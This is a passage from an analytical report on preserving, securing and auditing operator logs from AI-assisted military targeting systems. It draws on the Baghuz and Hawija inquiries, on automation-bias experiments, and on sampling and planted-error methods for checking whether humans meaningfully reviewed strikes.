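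The contract therefore has to specify in advance who owns the log, how long the company keeps it and who may order a hold on deletion. Investigators should be able to take a full copy without the company's permission, because the company may have a stake in the result. After the Minab strike, Palantir said that it was not responsible for finding deficiencies in the underlying data. A record of which warnings Maven generated, if any, could support or weaken that position, so Palantir should not choose which extracts investigators receive.

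A log is also of limited use if nobody can read it. Investigators need the version of the software that was running on the day of the strike to rebuild an operator's screen from stored interface data. The supplier could deposit a working copy of each version with the force, along with a description of the file format, so that the records stay readable after the contract ends or the company is sold.

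American defence contracts already require a contractor that discovers a cyber incident to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting it, so that the Pentagon can ask for them. A similar clause could apply after a strike, with a longer retention period.

Moving every log to a central government system would not solve the custody problem. Advana, the Pentagon's main data platform, collects data from 437 systems. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* reports that auditors found no effective process for monitoring who used Advana. Of 29 users with privileged access, 26 had received it without accurate and complete request forms. An investigator who took a targeting log from a platform run this way could not be sure who had been able to alter it.

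### How long to keep routine records

Allegations can arrive long after a strike. Korsak complained to the inspector general about Baghuz 140 days after the strike, and the Army's review began after 32 months. The Dutch parliament first received a detailed account of the 2015 bombing of Hawija, in Iraq, more than four years later. The farm worker injured at Barisha learned that Maven had played a part more than six years after the strike.

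Published retention periods from related fields are much shorter. The 90-day period in the American cyber clause would have ended before Korsak complained. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk civilian systems to be kept for at least six months, but it excludes military systems. Six months would have covered the complaint but not the Army review. A hold would have saved the records under either period, but only if somebody had ordered it in time and it had reached the right unit.

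Storage limits are a weak reason for keeping records only briefly. By the earlier estimates, a console in use around the clock produces about 8 terabytes of screen video a year but only 4.4 gigabytes of interface data. Ten years of interface data would fit on a memory stick, although the source files would need more space. A force could keep the interface data and source files for every nomination for at least ten years, and delete the video after a year or two unless a hold applied.

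Keeping logs for a long time leaves more for a spy to steal and extends the surveillance of staff who did nothing wrong. These are stronger reasons to restrict who can open old logs than to destroy them, since the people harmed by a strike usually have no say in when an allegation surfaces.

When the retention period ends, the software should record which files were deleted, on what date, under which rule and on whose authority. Without that record, investigators who are told "we no longer have it" may not be able to tell whether the file was deleted on schedule, whether someone destroyed it, or whether nobody has looked in the right place.

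### Alleged additions to the Baghuz strike log

A secret special operations unit, Task Force 9, had called in the Baghuz strike. According to The New York Times, the jet dropped one 500-pound bomb and, five minutes later, two 2,000-pound bombs on people fleeing the first. The strike log recorded the attack as self-defence. CENTCOM later said that 80 people had died, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it could not be sure about the other 60.

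Korsak told his superiors that the unit appeared to be adding details to the strike log to justify a self-defence strike. He later emailed the Senate Armed Services Committee that a unit had intentionally entered false strike log entries, according to a copy of the article on RallyPoint, a networking site for military personnel. These are the allegations of one officer, who had watched the aftermath and had access to classified material.

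Gene Tate, who examined the case for the inspector general's office, found other gaps. He obtained video from several drones but could not locate the footage from the task force's own drone, which the officer who ordered the strike had relied on. He also received two copies of the casualty report. In one, a task force lawyer and an operations officer had written that the strike might have broken the law of armed conflict. Tate said this opinion was missing from the copy he received from CENTCOM. He also said he was forced out of his job after criticising the office's leaders. A spokesperson for the office disputed his account of how it had handled the case.

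The later Army review, for which General Michael Garrett and a committee of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video, reached a different conclusion. Its public summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), finds that the ground commander did not violate the law of war, though he relied on data that were not fully accurate. Units missed reporting deadlines and never completed the steps needed to include the incident in reports to Congress. Garrett found no evidence that these failures were meant to conceal the strike, and agreed with the inspector general's office that Korsak's complaint was unsubstantiated.

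The summary never mentions the strike log. Garrett wrote that some of the complaint's assertions lacked evidence or rested on false information, but he did not say which. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2022) notes that the Pentagon did not publish the full report, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers compared earlier and later versions of the log, or whether earlier versions still existed.

Additions made after a strike can be innocent, because duty staff in a battle often fill in details when they have a moment. A log that kept every version and recorded the author and time of each addition would have let reviewers see whether the words supporting self-defence were there when the bombs fell. An automatic hold on every recording linked to the strike, including the task force's, would have protected the drone footage that Tate could not find.

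### The Hawija footage that was not overwritten

Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026) reports that Dutch F-16s record the aircraft's three displays, so the video shows what the pilot had in view on them. The video is stored on a removable disk, which the pilot takes to the debriefing. The pilot has to switch the recorder on and may pause it during uneventful stretches if the flight will outlast the disk's capacity.

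On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, and at least 70 civilians died. The next morning a Dutch F-16 flew over the site and filmed the damage for 4 minutes and 25 seconds. A commission of inquiry chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager repeatedly asked for this footage. In November 2022 the defence ministry told the commission that the recording had been overwritten, and the commission published its report in January 2025 without it.

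Two months later, questions from the newspaper de Volkskrant led the defence minister to ask staff what had happened to the footage. The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2025) told parliament on 27 March that staff had searched again and found it on a system at Leeuwarden air base. The Sorgdrager commission protested that the ministry had withheld a crucial source, and members of parliament quoted the protest to the ministry.

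A second commission, under the former chief prosecutor Harm Brouwer, investigated the recording's history and found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld it. According to the minister's summary in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), the originals had been in the mission's archives at the Leeuwarden and Volkel bases throughout the first inquiry. Staff had filed them correctly under the practice of the time. Brouwer blamed misunderstandings, staff changes, the passage of time and confusion over terms.

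The terms were easy to confuse. The Sorgdrager commission called the attack video and the overflight video the first and second "BDA", short for battle damage assessment. The Americans had made their own BDA from drone footage, so a request for "the BDA video" could have meant any of three recordings. Staff had also cut parts of the overflight video into a compilation, which they showed to the then minister on 9 June 2015 and later gave to the commission, but nobody recognised where the clips came from.

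Brouwer judged that the footage had little operational value because the American drone had taken sharper pictures. It mattered more for an inquiry into what people knew and when, because the Dutch unit in Jordan had its own video several days before the American material arrived and used it for a first estimate of the damage.

The missing safeguard was a catalogue with one entry per recording, giving a fixed number, the strike it belongs to, the location of every copy and the source of every clip. If there had also been a record of deletions, the official who wrote "overwritten" in 2022 would have had to find the entry that proved it. The ministry has promised better archiving and set up a permanent office to support outside inquiries. Sorgdrager's commission also wants written rules on what counts as mission information, explained to soldiers before they deploy.

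### The UK Special Forces server

In Britain, the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan is examining allegations that special forces soldiers unlawfully killed Afghans between 2010 and 2013, and whether the military investigated the allegations properly. Part of its work concerns a server at UK Special Forces headquarters from which data disappeared in 2016, before the Royal Military Police had copied the data for their own investigation.

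The deletion alone does not establish a motive, because technicians moving files to a new system could leave the same gap as officers destroying evidence. Whatever the motive, the unit whose soldiers were under investigation still controlled the machine after the police had asked for its contents.

The police knew where the data were, so a better catalogue would not have helped. They needed to copy the whole server before or at the moment they announced their interest, or have an outside body suspend the unit's administrator accounts until they could copy it. A recent backup that the headquarters could not reach would have given them a second chance to get the data, and a hash deposited earlier could have confirmed that the backup was complete.

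### The American database that lost its funding

Investigators also need to find the records of earlier strikes, since one inquiry rarely reveals whether a unit has made the same mistake before. The Pentagon was building a data management platform for this under a 2022 plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. It would have stored records of investigations, assessments and condolence payments in a standard form. Investigators could have used it to identify which strikes to request operator logs for, although it was not designed to archive the logs themselves.

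The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary had each proposed major changes, including scrapping or shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the law requires. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army had already stopped paying for the platform, and many of the specialist staff had left or moved to other posts.

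The report's summary says that by February 2025 the platform was on track for first use that October, but an appendix says that user testing had shown it to be unusable, with significant problems in its data management and interfaces. The Army had finished three of five planned test releases when funding ended, and it is uncertain whether the October date was realistic. The loss of the platform still leaves the center without the tool meant to help it carry out three of its nine legal purposes.

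Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was complying with the law and did not agree that it needed a plan to ensure this. The inspector general answered that the law requires more than appointing a responsible official, including uniform standards for recording data, and left the recommendation open. At a House hearing that week, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). By August the department was considering partially restoring the programme, Rose and Allam reported in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). If the programme were restored without the platform, it would have more people to investigate harm, but they would still have to search each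 command's files separately.

### Who could read the log

| Reader | What they could obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | Everything, immediately | It would be judging its own staff |
| Independent military investigator | The full log, and answers from the staff involved | Works for the same armed force, whose commanders can change the findings |
| Inspector general | Logs from many strikes, without waiting for a complaint | Can recommend changes but not order them |
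| Legislature | Secret briefings and documents, with control of funding as leverage | Few members and staff can see the most secret material |
| Court | Whatever it orders the government to produce | Slow, and governments can plead secrecy |
| International body | Hashes, and the records a state agrees to hand over | Usually cannot compel a state |
| Victims | A summary or redacted pages | Cannot check what is missing, and may not know who struck them |

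The unit needs immediate access to its own log so it can correct mistakes before the next strike. It should work from a copy, and only after someone outside the unit has secured the original.

A military investigator can be independent in some ways but not others. Garrett came from outside CENTCOM's chain of command when he reviewed Baghuz, but he had led the Army's forces in that region until ten days before the strike, as Military Times (2021) reported. His earlier command does not show bias, and the experience probably helped him, but it makes it harder for outsiders to accept a finding they cannot check.

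Inspectors general sometimes get less access than they are entitled to. Tate's team waited for CENTCOM to turn over evidence on Baghuz. During the evaluation of the civilian-harm plan, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, policy officials refused to let the inspector general's staff observe a meeting of the committee in charge of the plan and denied them access to the tool for tracking progress. Inspectors general therefore need both a legal right to operator logs and an account that opens the secured copy without approval from anyone in the command.

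Legislatures and special commissions depend heavily on their power to compel cooperation. The Sorgdrager commission suggested questioning soldiers under oath, and a briefing note from the Dutch Ministry of Defence advised the minister to say that the ministry could not do this. Testimony under oath might not have located the footage, because the staff who said it had been overwritten seem to have believed that. Direct access to the archives would have had a better chance of finding it.

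Victims generally see the least information, though they have the strongest interest in the answer. After the Baghuz review, CIVIC, a group that works for civilians in conflict, said it did not know whether investigators had consulted survivors or witnesses. Much of what the public knows about American strikes comes from freedom-of-information requests. Airwars notes that these requests produced 66 partly redacted pages of an investigation into the Kabul drone strike, and that more than a thousand assessments from the war against the Islamic State have also become public. A bereaved family in Hawija or Minab would struggle to make such a request, so journalists largely decide which cases become known.

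### Secrecy

Armed forces have a serious objection to sharing logs, and they can reasonably refuse to publish whole logs soon after a strike. A display record can reveal how sharp a drone's camera is, which phones an agency intercepts, and what score a building needs before software nominates it as a target. An enemy who knew that score could try to stay below it. A large set of viewing times could also show when a headquarters is overworked.

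Delaying publication deals with some of this. A drone's position is useless to an enemy within days, but a camera's limits may need to stay secret for the life of the aircraft, and an informant's identity for longer. The Dutch ministry published the Hawija overflight soon after finding it, almost ten years after the flight. But a government that chooses its own release date can choose a convenient one, as critics say the Pentagon has done by holding back the Minab report until after the midterm elections. A fixed release date that only someone outside the armed force can extend would limit this.

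Reviewers with security clearance can read everything immediately. That serves commanders and may satisfy a legislature, but the public still has to trust the reviewers. CIVIC complained that the military was asking people to trust its investigation of its own conduct at Baghuz. Using cleared reviewers works better if they come from outside the force and are free to report which records the force refused to provide.

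A redacted summary can carry more information than the Baghuz one did. The force could summarise the fictional warehouse strike without revealing any sensor or source: the analyst had the nomination open for 25 seconds and the imagery for 11, nobody opened the collateral-damage estimate, and the log has no record of what the commander viewed before releasing the weapon. An auditor could answer most of the audit questions from those lines. If the force published the summary with the hash of the full log, anyone who obtained the log later could check that it was the same one the reviewer had read.

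## Judging from the log whether a person exercised control

An auditor with the full log of the fictional warehouse strike still could not tell whether the analyst made a decision. The 25 seconds of entries are consistent with several very different accounts of the morning, and in some of them the analyst knew the target well. The auditor has to work out which other records would exist if each account were true, and then look for them.

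### Four explanations for 25 seconds

In the least favourable version, the approval was nominal, and the analyst saw a building at the location given in the file and clicked to approve. One short review can't establish this, since every reviewer has quick ones. The same person's other reviews are more informative. An analyst who spends 25 seconds on both an isolated shed and a warehouse beside a block of flats is not fitting the effort to the target. If the analyst spent nine minutes on most warehouses but 25 seconds on this one, the auditor should find out what was different about it.

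The analyst may instead have studied the warehouse the day before and opened the file at 10:02 only to check that nothing had changed. Earlier sessions would then show the same account opening the same documents, perhaps under a previous nomination number. The auditor also has to compare versions, because forty minutes spent on version 2 is weak evidence of control if version 3 added a new image of the building that arrived overnight.

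A colleague may have explained the evidence to the analyst aloud. In a targeting cell, intercom audio or a chat message might record the briefing, or a duty roster might at least show that the colleague was in the room. The content of the briefing matters more than the fact that it took place. If the colleague said, "They've rebuilt the roof since that image, and two families have moved in next door," the analyst had information to weigh. "This one's fine, the colonel wants it by ten" is closer to an instruction, and an approval that follows it may still be nominal.

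The analyst may also have been looking at the collateral-damage estimate or a live drone feed in another program on a second screen. That program's log would show whether the estimate or feed was open, and under whose account. A shared wall display is weaker evidence that the analyst saw either one, because it is visible to everyone in the room and the analyst may not have looked at it.

Investigators should take the analyst's account before showing them the log. An analyst who has just read that they closed the imagery at 10:02:57 knows they need an explanation, and may sincerely but mistakenly cite a briefing from a different day.

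How much a missing record should count depends on how likely the activity was to leave one. Suppose an auditor initially considers earlier study and nominal approval equally likely, knows that the recorder captures 95% of file openings, and finds no earlier session. Nominal approval would always produce that result, while earlier study at the console would produce it only 5% of the time, so the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of nominal approval. But if analysts do a third of their preparation from printouts, earlier study would leave no entry about 37% of the time, and the odds fall to less than 3 to 1. The auditor therefore has to learn how the unit works before drawing conclusions from a missing record.

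### How closely logged time matches attention

Hospitals offer useful evidence on how software logs compare with what people were doing. Electronic health records log their users' actions, and researchers have checked those logs by observing the users directly. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* treats such time-and-motion observation as the gold standard for validating the logs.

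*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log entries with an observer's timings for 101 clinic visits. The two agreed closely on average, differing by 0.2 for doctors' log-ins and 0.3 for their log-offs, apparently in minutes. The differences for individual entries varied much more, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.9. If the log-in and log-off errors were independent, the error in the length of a single session would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 minutes, the square root of 1.5² + 1.9².

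An error of that size would make the recorded length of a 25-second review useless. Some of it probably comes from the observers or from mismatched clocks, and a targeting console that times the start and end of a review with one clock would avoid that part. But the clinic figures suggest that a measure can be accurate across hundreds of reviews and still be badly wrong about a single one.

Logs also omit work that people do away from the software. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research based on such logs, found 22 articles that mentioned this limitation and 17 that argued current measures may systematically underestimate use. Another 15 said that researchers need qualitative methods, such as interviews, to understand the context of the work and the reasons for it.

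Measured active time depends on what counts as activity. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, an observer counted any typing, clicking or mouse movement as work in the record, even during a conversation, and recorded pauses of more than three seconds separately. Under a similar rule, an analyst who studied an image for 11 seconds without touching the controls would be credited with at most three seconds of activity, while one who kept moving the mouse during an unrelated conversation would be credited with all 11. An auditor should report open time and active time separately and treat neither as a measure of attention.

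An eye tracker comes closer than a record of viewing time to showing how a person examined a file. In *Sex Differences in Electronic Health Record Navigation Strategies*, doctors read a written handover and then had ten minutes with the record of a simulated intensive-care patient while a tracker followed their gaze. Some scanned quickly and others fixed on fewer points for longer, so they examined the record differently in the same ten minutes. The handover also shows that a reader can open a file already knowing much of what is in it.

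Even a record of where an operator looked would not establish that they recognised what was there. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule in the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. An operator searching a video for weapons could miss a child in the same way, even though a perfect record of the display would show the child.

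A long review doesn't guarantee a good one either. According to *Out of three or four in a room*, the intelligence behind the 2021 Kabul strike included eight hours of drone footage, and the military investigation suggested that the team had misinterpreted this intelligence.

Short durations are more useful to an auditor than long ones because they limit what a person can have done. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 100 words in 25 seconds, so the warehouse analyst could not have read a three-page collateral-damage estimate in that time, even if it had been open. An auditor who knows what was in the file can often tell that a review was too short, but no duration guarantees that a review was adequate.

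### What a rejection rate hides

Overrides seem to be better evidence of control than review time, because a person who rejects a target has clearly acted. But the override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. If a reviewer rejects 10 of 1,000 recommendations and a later check finds that 100 of the 1,000 were wrong, the reviewer approved at least 90 wrong recommendations.

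Without the later check, the log would show a rejection rate of 1%, which fits all of the following cases:

| Case | Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, reviewer who catches one error in ten | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poor software, reviewer who rejects one in a hundred at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
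| Perfect software, reviewer who distrusts it slightly | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In symbols, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects:

rejection rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The auditor can read the left-hand side of the equation from the log. The three quantities on the right have to come from other sources, and a later check is the only direct way to get them for real nominations.

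The people doing that check need the file as it stood at the time of approval. If only evidence collected afterwards revealed 60 of the 100 errors, no reviewer could have caught those from the screen. That leaves 40 catchable errors, of which the reviewer approved at least 30, still a poor record. The checkers must also examine rejected nominations. These are not struck, so checks that start from strike results will never find the good targets that a reviewer rejected.

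A rejection rate also covers only the targets that reached the screen. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) uses the term "triage trap" for software workflows that narrow a commander's options before the commander knows that a choice has been made. The commander has nothing to override because the alternatives never appear, whereas in ordinary over-trust the person sees them and discounts them. To detect this, an auditor needs the software's complete list of candidates, including those below the cut-off, and someone has to review a sample of the candidates the software left out.

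### Experiments on trust in a machine's advice

Automation bias is excess trust in a machine's advice, while algorithm aversion is the rejection of good advice because a machine gave it. If operators are generally prone to automation bias, an auditor has more reason to suspect a short, uncritical review. Another article in War on the Rocks calls automation bias well documented and predicts that it will intensify as AI becomes more capable. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, objects that claims about automation bias in targeting often come without evidence. He warns in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that repetition could turn the assumption into conventional wisdom.

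The largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

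In a smaller experiment, experience protected readers more fully against false AI findings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, each read once with AI findings and once without. On scans with false AI findings, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With only 30 readings per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect on the experts.

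Military evidence suggests a different conclusion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

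In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public in trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them.

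Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 44% to 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues classify as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. It covers 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected if no such cadets were excluded (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

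The cadets were volunteers on an introductory course, they were tested three years after the public, and no lives depended on the aircraft. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst might never query a stale file because no warning appeared.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting by testing a replica of a military decision-support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed this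 difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

That result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to software, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. A reviewer can approve fewer strikes when software proposes them than when an officer does, and still approve many bad ones from both. Participants also knew they were in a study, and an analyst in the tenth hour of a night shift may take less care.

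People may even disregard the software entirely. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, where earlier work had relied on surveys. It found that researchers can't assume people give any weight to the data from a decision-support tool. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output, saying that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. The official inquiry supports the claim that the output was correct only for the aircraft's altitude. On either account, the mistake was an override or something like one.

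The experiments differ too much for an auditor to take a general rate of over-trust from them. But the West Point method of having participants answer before they saw the advice would work in a log, because it lets anyone reading the results tell when the advice changed an answer. For one nomination in twenty, chosen at random, a console could show the images first, ask the analyst what the building is, and only then reveal the software's classification. The log would then contain a judgement that the software could not have influenced, at least through that screen.

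### Planted errors in exercises

A commander can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by planting some in an exercise. Staff prepare a set of target nominations, insert faults such as a school still labelled as a military site or a collateral damage estimate that omits a neighbouring house, and count how many the reviewers reject or correct. If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted faults, the catch rate is 75%. The standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200, or about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%.

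That interval assumes 200 independent results. If ten reviewers handled 20 faults each, results from the same reviewer will tend to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the interval widens to about 65% to 85%. The exercise must also include plenty of sound nominations, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every fault.

The test should stay in exercises. In live operations, a planted fault is a false target that could be struck if a safeguard failed. False entries could also spread into other databases. Operators who knew about the practice might mistake a doubtful real target for a test and take it less seriously.

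Planting faults only in exercises makes reviewers more attentive, because they expect a test. Frequent faults can also put them on guard. In the mammography study 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which would alert most people eventually. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more over-trust errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An exercise with many planted faults may therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they are with software that is usually right. But planting 200 faults at a rate of 1% takes 20,000 nominations, or about 67 analyst shifts at 300 nominations each. Most forces would have to use a higher rate and treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

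Anna Mysyshyn, the Ukrainian researcher who testified to Congress, said tests should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system, according to Military Times. Exercises can easily include both. If a reviewer spots a fault but has no quick way to stop it, that should count as a failure of the console.

Exercise results help auditors interpret the field log. If reviewers catch 75% of faults in exercises and wrongly reject almost nothing, 10 rejections in 1,000 real recommendations would suggest about 13 errors, of which they approved three. If a later check finds 100 errors, the reviewers caught a much smaller share in real operations than in exercises, and an auditor should look at workload and orders. Exercises can also help auditors interpret review times. Suppose reviewers who spent under 30 seconds caught 20% of faults and those who spent more than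 two minutes caught 85%. The warehouse analyst's 25 seconds would then be much stronger evidence of an inadequate review.

### Auditing strikes that nobody has complained about

Most post-strike investigations start with a report of harm. An auditor who sees only those cases can't compare how people reviewed those targets with how they reviewed the rest. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, raised the wider issue at the same hearing as Mysyshyn when he asked how far the Pentagon was collecting data and verifying the accuracy of targets across thousands of strikes.

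Knowing that civilians died also affects the verdict. The legal scholars Levy and Broude gave survey participants the same facts about a military decision, but told some that civilians had died and others that none had. Pursuit's *How do you judge tough military decisions?* reports that the outcome biased judgements in every group, although the legal test is what the attacker could expect beforehand. Auditors can reduce this bias by reading the log up to the moment of release and writing down their view before anyone tells them what the weapon hit.

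In 2022 Ben Waldman, a former Army officer, and Michel Paradis, a former Pentagon lawyer, proposed in Lawfare automatic audits after strikes that had bypassed the normal targeting process. They were most concerned about self-defence strikes. An Air Force officer had told The New York Times that these made up about 80% of US sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018. Under the proposal, a unit that had followed every step of the process would face a light check, and the audit would be more thorough the more steps a unit had skipped.

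They took part of the idea from Israel's Supreme Court, which had allowed targeted killings only if a thorough and independent investigation followed each one. They argue that people take more care when they are certain someone will check. Routine audits would also build up data on which partner forces supply reliable information. The proposal is aimed at self-defence strikes, but it would be hardest to carry out for them. A study by the research organisation RAND found that the team tracking civilian casualties received significantly less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. An operator log that starts automatically would therefore help most for these strikes.

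An armed force that launches a thousand strikes in a day can't audit them all, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a common failure. If 5% of approvals lacked any review, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. If only 1% lacked review, the auditor would need a sample of 299 for the same chance.

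Auditors may fail to recognise an unreviewed approval even when it is in their sample. If they spot only half of them, because the others have a plausible briefing behind them, the sample has to grow from 59 files to 119. Finding no unreviewed approvals in 59 files is good evidence that fewer than about 5% of all approvals lacked review, assuming auditors would have noticed them, but there could still be 40 in every thousand.

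Someone outside the unit should draw the sample after the approvals are final, so that staff can't prepare the chosen files. The auditor may then add extra cases from the riskiest groups, such as strikes with very short reviews, strikes with high expected harm or strikes in self-defence, as long as the report keeps them separate from the random sample. Mixing the two would make the whole unit look worse than it is. The sample can't include a strike that nobody logged, so the comparison with weapon stocks has to come first.

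### When operators learn the measure

One objection is that operators will learn to satisfy whatever the auditor counts. If headquarters requires every review to last at least 60 seconds, an analyst can open the file, wait without reading it, and approve the target after 61 seconds. If headquarters expects a rejection rate of 5%, staff will refuse some harmless targets each week, or add weak ones to the list so that they can refuse them. If staff must open the collateral-damage estimate, they will open it behind another window without reading it.

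American forces have a history of getting around procedural checks. Units could skip the reviews by calling a strike self-defence, and Waldman and Paradis argue that nothing discouraged them from using the label routinely. Operators would probably find ways around a minimum viewing time too.

A minimum review time can also do harm when everyone obeys it. An analyst might have 300 nominations to review in a 12-hour shift, of which 270 are simple and need only 20 seconds each. The simple ones then take an hour and a half, leaving 21 minutes for each of the 30 difficult ones. With a 60-second minimum, the simple ones take four and a half hours, leaving 15 minutes for each difficult one. The shortest review in the log is now three times as long, but each difficult nomination gets over a quarter less time.

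The best way to discourage faking is to avoid making any single measure a target. An auditor can use time on task to decide which files to open without telling operators that a particular duration is safe. Faking also leaves traces. If a third of a unit's reviews end between 60 and 63 seconds, with no scrolling or zooming after the first five seconds, someone is waiting for a minimum time to pass. To fake a review convincingly, an operator would have to open the right documents in a sensible order and stay on the relevant page, which is already a good part of the review.

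Tests with planted errors are harder to pass without checking the target, because the analyst has to find the fault. Teams can still learn the style of the people who write the tests, so different staff should write them each time and draw on real mistakes. In random audits, an auditor can also ask the analyst why they approved a given target. An analyst who merely waited before approving it will struggle to answer, but after six months so will one who checked it properly, so the interviews should take place within days of the approval.

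How commanders use the results matters as much as the choice of measure. If an analyst's promotion depends on viewing times, those times will become unreliable. A force could use routine measures to fix consoles, staffing and training, and reserve discipline for findings that an investigator has tested against other evidence. It can't promise analysts immunity, because the same log may later become evidence of a crime.

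Sometimes an auditor should examine the command rather than the operator. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether people treat judgement as an obligation or an obstacle. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault, even though the log will resemble one left by credulous analysts. They think something like this may have happened with Lavender. In their view, the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong, and they point to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. An auditor who finds a hundred short reviews therefore needs to check the unit's orders, its staffing and any daily quota for targets before blaming the operators.

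### Which findings a log can support

One reliable fact can be enough to show that a review was impossible. For example, the images may have reached the console after the approval, or the software may have offered no way to refuse. If one account approved targets at two distant bases in the same minute, the named person did not make at least one of those approvals. If the clocks and the recorder were working correctly, testimony that the staff work carefully can't outweigh such evidence.

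Finding that no review occurred takes longer, because the auditor has to rule out other explanations. In the warehouse case, suppose the recorder was working and logged no account opening the estimate at any console, no other program had the file, the intercom audio contained no briefing, and the analyst could not describe one. The auditor could then find that the analyst approved the target without considering the estimate of civilian harm. The auditor could not extend that finding to the commander, whose console may not have recorded when files were opened.

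To judge whether a person exercised control, an auditor needs a standard for what control involves. *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, argues that human control should act as a fail-safe against breaches of IHL, make accountability possible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. Planted errors and later checks test how well reviewers act as a fail-safe. A reliable record of who approved which version supports accountability. The auditor has only indirect evidence that a moral agent made the decision, such as an edit, a question to a lawyer or a refusal.

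A log can provide persuasive evidence that an officer exercised control. If an officer spent 20 minutes with a file, asked for a newer image, and moved the strike from midday to night after reading the estimate, the log would support a finding that the officer examined the target and could have refused it. Whether the officer was right to approve it is a separate question of evidence and law. An auditor could show the same screens to five experienced officers, without telling them the outcome, and ask each what they would have done. If three would have approved the strike and two would have refused, the auditor would know that the case was hard, but not which officers had judged it correctly.

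## What existing law and military rules require

Failing to log the fictional warehouse strike would probably not, by itself, break any rule of IHL. Armed forces must take care before they attack and deal with suspected violations afterwards, but very few rules govern what they record in between. The duties to take precautions, investigate and keep records come from different texts, and a force can meet one while failing the others.

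### Precautions, investigations and records

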